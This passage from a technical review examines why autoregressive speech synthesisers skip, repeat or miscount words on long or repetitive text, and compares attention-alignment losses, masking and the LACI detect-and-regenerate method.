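Restricting two heads out of 192 removed about an eighth of the errors, so these heads affect the model's speech. Restricting the whole layer barely helped, presumably because the other heads must attend elsewhere. Most of the remaining errors were substitutions, many of which may be mispronunciations or recogniser mistakes. Deletions and insertions together fell from 1.58% to 1.30%.

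The method also depends on a good estimate of the current position. In one version, the error rate rose to 6.7% when the researchers estimated the position from the text token with the largest weight in the previous step, instead of fitting a path to all the steps. A single unfocused step could move the permitted window back to an earlier part of the text.

### Training the alignment heads

Wang, Du and colleagues strengthened the alignment during training instead. They reserved half the heads in layers 8 and 9 of CosyVoice2 for alignment and let them attend only to the text. For each of these heads, they took the best path $P$ from the Optimal Alignment Score and added a loss that is small when most of the attention weight in $A$ lies on it:

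$$L = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} \ln A_{i,P_i}$$

Here $S$ is the number of audio tokens. A step with a weight of 0.9 on the path adds 0.11 to the sum, while one with a weight of 0.3 adds 1.20.

In a second method, the researchers used a trained CosyVoice2 as a teacher. They took the path from its best alignment head and trained a new student model to predict the matching text token along with each audio token. Since the teacher's path is least reliable at the boundaries between text tokens, the student had to predict each text token only once, at a randomly chosen step. The student did not receive its own text predictions as input, so mistakes in them could not accumulate.

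A text token alone does not distinguish one copy of a repeated phrase from another. The final version of the student therefore also predicts a "progress bar", the fraction of the speech that is complete by the end of each text token. If three tokens last 2, 3 and 3 steps, their values are 0.25, 0.63 and 1. The table shows word error rates on two Chinese test sets.

| Training of CosyVoice2 | Hard text, Seed-TTS-Eval | Hard text, CV3-Eval | Ordinary text, Seed-TTS-Eval |
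|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.6% | 10.2% | 1.9% |
| Reserved heads, no alignment loss | 13.9% | 10.4% | 1.8% |
| Reserved heads with alignment loss | 11.5% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Student that predicts text tokens | 10.6% | 8.1% | 2.0% |
| Student that also predicts progress | 10.0% | 6.7% | 1.9% |

Reserving the heads did not help by itself, so the improvement in the third row came from the loss. Nearly all the gains were on hard text. The best model still made about three quarters of the original errors on one hard test and two thirds on the other. The progress value helped even though it does not act on attention directly, which suggests that the model had lacked information about its overall position in the text.

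### Sharper attention is not always better

The loss in the formula above rewards sharp attention along a path. Zhou and colleagues found that it can do this too strongly. They started from a synthesiser with 530 million parameters and three alignment heads, and trained it further with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of outputs for the same text and trains the model to make the better output more probable relative to the worse one. Their method, AlignDPO, adds a CTC loss on the alignment heads, but only for the better output of each pair.

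This loss depends on both how sharp attention is and whether it follows the text, while entropy measures only sharpness. The researchers tested the models on 706 English sentences and used a detector to flag hallucinations, defined as skipped, repeated or invented content words. The entropy and CTC columns describe the alignment heads in free-running generation. Lower entropy means sharper attention, and lower CTC values mean better-aligned attention.

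| Training after the base model | Entropy | CTC loss | Sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 2.67 | 29.8% |
| CTC loss on all ordinary training data | 0.08 | 2.12 | 28.6% |
| DPO | 0.84 | 1.70 | 15.0% |
| AlignDPO | 0.48 | 1.13 | 11.3% |
| CTC loss on all data, then AlignDPO | 0.07 | 1.61 | 15.6% |

The model in the second row, which Zhou and colleagues call "confidently misaligned", had very sharp attention but hallucinated almost as often as the base model. The CTC loss predicts the number of hallucinations better than the entropy does, although it doesn't rank the models perfectly. Neekhara and colleagues had earlier seen an extreme case of this misalignment. When they trained with a CTC loss but without the near-diagonal starting pattern, attention moved steadily forward without matching the audio, and the model produced no speech.

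Only about half the sentences the detector flagged contained real hallucinations, so the percentages are too high. When people checked about 53 clips from each of three models, they found hallucinations in 24 from the base model, 10 from DPO and 5 from AlignDPO, which confirms the detector's ranking of the models.

Plain DPO halved the number of flagged sentences while barely changing the attention maps under teacher forcing, so much of the improvement came from training on good and bad outputs, without training attention directly. The additional benefit of the CTC loss was proportionally smaller on difficult input. On ordinary sentences, AlignDPO reduced the word error rate from plain DPO's 7.0% to 5.2%. On 500 long sentences with tongue twisters, postcodes and false starts, the rate fell only from 29.7% to 27.0%, and 29.6% of the outputs still had at least four wrong content words. Applying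 the CTC loss to the worse outputs as well removed the benefit on this hard set, perhaps because it taught the model to align its attention with faulty speech.

Sharp attention also interacts badly with the mask that Hankun Wang and colleagues apply during generation. The size of their window depends on a head's entropy:

$$\rho = \text{round}(8H) + 1$$

The radius $\rho$ is 5 when $H = 0.48$, so the head can attend to nine text tokens, and 2 when $H = 0.07$, so it can attend to only three. The mask reduced the share of flagged sentences from 29.8% to 22.2% for the base model and from 11.3% to 9.6% for AlignDPO, but raised it from 15.6% to 61.9% for the model in the last row of the table.

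A wider fixed window brought the share back down to 17.4%, so the narrow window evidently caused most of the increase. If attention is on the wrong word and the window covers only three tokens, the head cannot reach the right one. Zhou and colleagues instead conclude that the over-sharpened model has an intrinsic weakness, since no window improved it.

### Detecting a failure and going back

A mask that is always on can harm speech that would otherwise have been correct. Localized Attention-Constrained Inference (LACI), which Wang, Durmuş and colleagues introduced in September 2026, applies the mask only after an error occurs.

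LACI takes the text token with the largest weight in an alignment head as the current reading position. It divides the text into equal bins and counts how many generation steps the reading position spends in each. If a bin normally takes about 60 steps and the reading position moves on after four, LACI detects a skip. If the reading position stays for 300 steps, LACI detects a stall, which usually means that the model is repeating itself or adding words that aren't in the text. LACI ends the speech once the reading position has spent the normal number of steps in the last bin, so the model cannot keep speaking after the text is finished.

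LACI takes a few seconds of audio to detect a failure. It then discards the speech back to the point where the problem began and regenerates it with a new random seed, masking the alignment heads until the speech has passed the point of detection. If the new attempt also fails, LACI tries again, up to a fixed limit. The best software for Qwen3-TTS generates speech several times faster than real time, so LACI can correct a failure before the listener reaches it.

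The researchers tested LACI on the customer-support transcripts described earlier. The table gives the worst-of-10 word error rates.

| Model | Words in the text | No mask | Mask always on | LACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS-0.6B | under 500 | 5.4% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-TTS-0.6B | 500–1,000 | 6.5% | 9.3% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-TTS-0.6B | 1,000–1,500 | 11.2% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-TTS-0.6B | over 1,500 | 35.2% | 11.5% | 3.4% |
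| Qwen3-TTS-1.7B | over 1,500 | 47.8% | 22.7% | 4.2% |
| VoxCPM2 | 1,000–1,300 | 16.3% | 4.3% | 8.1% |
| VoxCPM2 | over 1,300 | 35.0% | 36.6% | 32.3% |

With LACI, both Qwen3-TTS models read the longest texts about as reliably as short ones. The permanent mask also helped on long texts but hurt on shorter ones. In voice cloning with a two-minute recording of the speaker, LACI reduced the share of outputs with a word error rate above 30% from 26% to below 1%.

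Wang, Durmuş and colleagues attribute the whole difference between short and long texts to misaligned attention. The detector's success shows that attention in these heads goes wrong at close enough to the same times as the speech to be a useful signal. It is less clear what repairs the speech, because LACI removes the faulty audio from the model's input, changes the random seed and masks attention all at once. The permanent mask, which changed only attention, left many more errors. Much of LACI's advantage may therefore come from going back and choosing different tokens, but the comparison does not separate the effects of those two steps.

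With VoxCPM2, both methods worked less well beyond 1,300 words. Between 1,000 and 1,300 words, LACI reduced the share of outputs with a long skip or hallucination from 15.3% to 3.3%, and the permanent mask reduced it to 2.0%. Beyond 1,300 words, the share was 70% without a mask, 57% with LACI and 34% with the permanent mask. Even with the permanent mask, the worst outputs were as bad as before. The researchers think that the model cannot stay coherent for so long. A failure that returns on every new attempt would fit this explanation, since a new seed and a brief mask do not change the length of the earlier audio.

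*MagpieTTS-LF* (Ghosh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder-decoder synthesiser with a softer mask, which multiplies the attention weights by fixed factors and then renormalises them. The factor is 1 for the token after the current position, 0.8 for the current token and the one two places ahead, 0.2 at the edges of the window and 0.1 everywhere else. For example, in "call me back then call me later", with one token per word, the model might be at "then" with a score of 3 for each "call". The second "call" then gets a weight of 0.83 and the first gets 0.08, whereas each would get 0.44 without the mask. A hard mask would reduce the first to zero, but the soft mask still lets the model attend to the right word if the estimated position is wrong.

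On 20 passages lasting three to four minutes, this system had a word error rate of 2.5%, compared with 4.5% for Qwen3-TTS. But it processes the text one sentence at a time and carries some context over to the next sentence, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from the soft mask.

### Repetition at a fixed length

Long texts contain more repeated words and phrases than short ones. In September 2026, Borodin and colleagues, whose test of speech recognisers appeared earlier, separated the effects of length and repetition. They wrote sentences such as "The dog was very very very big and it ran across the field", with up to 32 copies of one word. For each sentence with at least two copies, they made a control of the same length by replacing the copies with different words, such as "quite really truly". A reading counted as correct only if it contained exactly the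 right number of copies or replacement words.

The main test covered six models: three sizes of Llasa, two of Qwen3-TTS, and XTTS-v2. With fewer than six copies, repeated sentences were no harder than controls. With six or more, the models read 94.3% of the controls correctly but only 18.2% of the repeated sentences. Accuracy on the repeated sentences fell from 40.5% with six copies to 6.8% with 32. With eight or more, about half of the readings had too few copies and just over a third had too many.

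This is a strict test, since a single missing word counts as a failure. In the median reading of a repeated sentence, the count was about 8% too low, or two missing copies out of 24. The researchers also chose the threshold of six after seeing where the results diverged. Over the whole range, the gap was 47 percentage points instead of 76, though it remained large under every reasonable choice they tried. They predicted a gap of 65 points for CosyVoice2 before testing it and found 64, but the prediction's uncertainty range ran from 6 to 93, so the close match was partly luck.

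Two independent language models assigned the controls a lower probability than the repeated sentences in most pairs, so the repeated sentences were not simply stranger text. Changing how the synthesiser picks tokens did not help. With the repetition-aware sampling from *VALL-E 2*, which picks again if a token has occurred too often in the last few steps, the gap for the smaller Qwen3-TTS model was 94 points, compared with 92 without it.

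The failure can also occur when identical words are not next to each other. The researchers kept the sequence length fixed and varied the period, which is the number of different words before the sequence starts again. For example, "very very very very" has a period of 1 and "quite really quite really" has a period of 2. The table shows the share of correct readings for sequences of 24 words, over four models.

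| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct readings | 8.5% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 75.2% | 90.0% | 92.9% |

Accuracy rises steadily with the period, as one would expect if a model finds its place from the last few words and more words make each place easier to distinguish. Adding commas, full stops or "and" between identical copies made almost no difference. It remains unclear whether the regular order or the small vocabulary causes the problem. Shuffling the words at period 4 improved both Qwen3-TTS models by 18 points, made no clear difference to Llasa-1B and made XTTS-v2 30 points worse.

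Two other models, VITS and F5-TTS, generate all their speech in parallel, so they do not build on their own earlier output. Repetition did not hurt VITS, which read 65.6% of the repeated sentences and 58.9% of the controls correctly. F5-TTS read 25.6% of the repeated sentences and 85.6% of the controls correctly, so the failure does not require an autoregressive decoder.

Borodin and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the two models determine length. VITS predicts a duration for every input token, so each copy of a word gets its own stretch of sound. F5-TTS estimates only the total length and then fits the words into it. To test part of this idea, the researchers gave F5-TTS a suitable total length. Correct readings rose from 43.3% to 76.7% with fewer than 12 copies but stayed at 16.7% with 12 or more, so the right amount of time did not help the model place that many copies.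 The explanation rests on only two models, but it agrees with the earlier success of synthesisers that assign each phoneme a duration.

### Did attention cause the miscounting?

A simple explanation for the miscounting is that attention spreads almost equally over all the copies, as it did over the two copies of "call" in the earlier example. If so, readings with more even attention should have less accurate counts.

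Borodin and colleagues found evidence against both predictions. The attention scores of the copies differed by 1.23, a 3.4-fold difference in weight. Among readings by the same model with the same number of copies, flatter attention correlated with better counting (0.59). Two other measures of flatness gave correlations of 0.43 and 0.55. All three correlations were close to zero or uncertain in the controls.

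Their supplementary material nevertheless describes attention over the copies as near-uniform overall. The two descriptions can both be accurate, because attention can have nearly maximal entropy and still contain a usable difference between copies. For example, if half of 32 copies each have 3.4 times the weight of each of the others, the entropy is still 95% of its maximum.

Uneven attention might also be a result of the stall, since a decoder that stalls keeps attending to the same copy, while one that reads every copy in turn attends to all of them about equally. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, and only an experiment that changes the attention could settle it. Their finding therefore counts against the idea that spread-out attention causes miscounting, but it does not rule out attention to the wrong copy as a cause. They also measured attention over the copies in general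 and did not examine the alignment heads separately.

The models' hidden states contained some information about the number of copies in the text, even when the speech had the wrong number. A linear predictor could estimate the number in the text from states late in the reading, with a median $R^2$ of 0.48 (where 1 would be perfect). This is different from knowing how many copies the model has already spoken. With 48 to 128 copies, the predictor was no better than a constant guess for two of five models. For two others, the length of the audio alone predicted the number at least as well.

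Another hypothesis was that each copy moves the decoder towards the same state, until it can no longer distinguish one repetition from the next. Researchers had suspected something similar when a speech recogniser looped on joined copies of one recording. To test the hypothesis, Borodin and colleagues calculated $q$, the largest factor by which a small difference between two states can grow from one copy to the next. If $q$ were below 1, every such difference would shrink and the states would converge. The typical value of $q$ ranged from 21 to 348 across the five models they measured.

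This refutes the strict version of the hypothesis but not every version. A large $q$ means that differences can grow in at least one direction, but they may still shrink in others. An alternative estimate, based on the typical spread of the states, was below 1. During repetition, new distinguishable states also appeared at about half the rate in the controls. The researchers could not change the count by editing the hidden states directly, but their method also failed to change a property that the model clearly encoded, so the result was inconclusive.

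### Do the studies of length and repetition conflict?

Wang, Durmuş and colleagues found that reliability fell as natural text got longer, while Borodin and colleagues concluded that repetition rather than length breaks these models. The results are compatible because they cover different text lengths. The main repetition test used sentences of up to about 45 words. Qwen3-TTS read customer-support transcripts of several hundred words with little trouble, so its problems with length begin far beyond 45 words.

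Length did matter when Borodin and colleagues extended their test. The median reading of the controls, which were lists of different words, contained 46 of 48 words but only 66.5 of 128. Readings of repeated sentences were far worse, with a median of 17 copies out of 128. A list of 128 unrelated words is harder to follow than a conversation, which may be why length caused problems so early.

The studies also count different errors. Most of the miscounts in the repetition test are too small to count as skips in the LACI study, since a reading 8% short of 32 copies lacks only two or three words, not ten. Errors of that size would barely change the word error rate of a 1,500-word transcript. LACI might not detect them either, because its bins are long enough to hide a few missing words.

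Repeated phrases may account for some of the effect of length in natural text. Phrases are more likely to recur in a longer text, and support calls contain many set phrases. The longest test texts were several calls joined together, so greetings and standard questions probably recurred. Neither study measured how often phrases recurred in the long transcripts or whether failures began at repeated phrases.

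Length can also cause skipping without any repetition. Lim, Woo and Kim (2026), in *Speaking Longer Than Learned*, studied VoXtream2, a synthesiser that starts speaking before it has received the whole text. At each frame it predicts how many phonemes to move forward, from none to three, so it does not need attention to find its place. Its training clips were 625 frames (50 seconds) long. To speak for longer, it discards older audio whenever it reaches frame 625, renumbers the remaining frames and continues.

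The model skipped more words near the end of this range, which could have been because the frame numbers were high or because earlier audio had been discarded. Lim and colleagues therefore delayed the discarding until frame 900. Near frame 625, the model still sped up to 2.6 times its normal pace through the text, the share of deleted words rose from 0.7% to 16.6%, and the word error rate rose from 7.3% to 49.8%. The error rate changed little when the model later discarded the older audio. In training, such high frame numbers had occurred only near the end of a clip, when little text was left, so the model may have learned to associate them with finishing.

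Restarting at frame 375 kept the model from reaching the problematic numbers and lowered its overall word error rate from 8.6% to 4.8% without retraining. Increasing the attention to the original voice sample lowered the rate further, to 3.6%, and kept the voice more consistent. A limit of 250 frames was worse than 375, probably because the model had too little recent audio.

The results for individual models also suggest that long texts and repeated words test different abilities. Of the six models in the repetition test, Qwen3-TTS-1.7B produced the right number of copies most often, in 38.9% of readings compared with 7.9% for the 0.6B model. On transcripts of more than 1,500 words, however, the 1.7B model was less reliable than the 0.6B model. Lim and colleagues found that the 1.7B model read audiobook text with an error rate of 1.6% over recordings of up to four minutes, so its problems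 with length seem to begin beyond that point. The studies used different versions of the model, which may explain some of the difference. Nobody has yet run LACI on the repeated sentences, which would show whether the alignment heads stop tracking the position in the text when a model produces the wrong number of copies.
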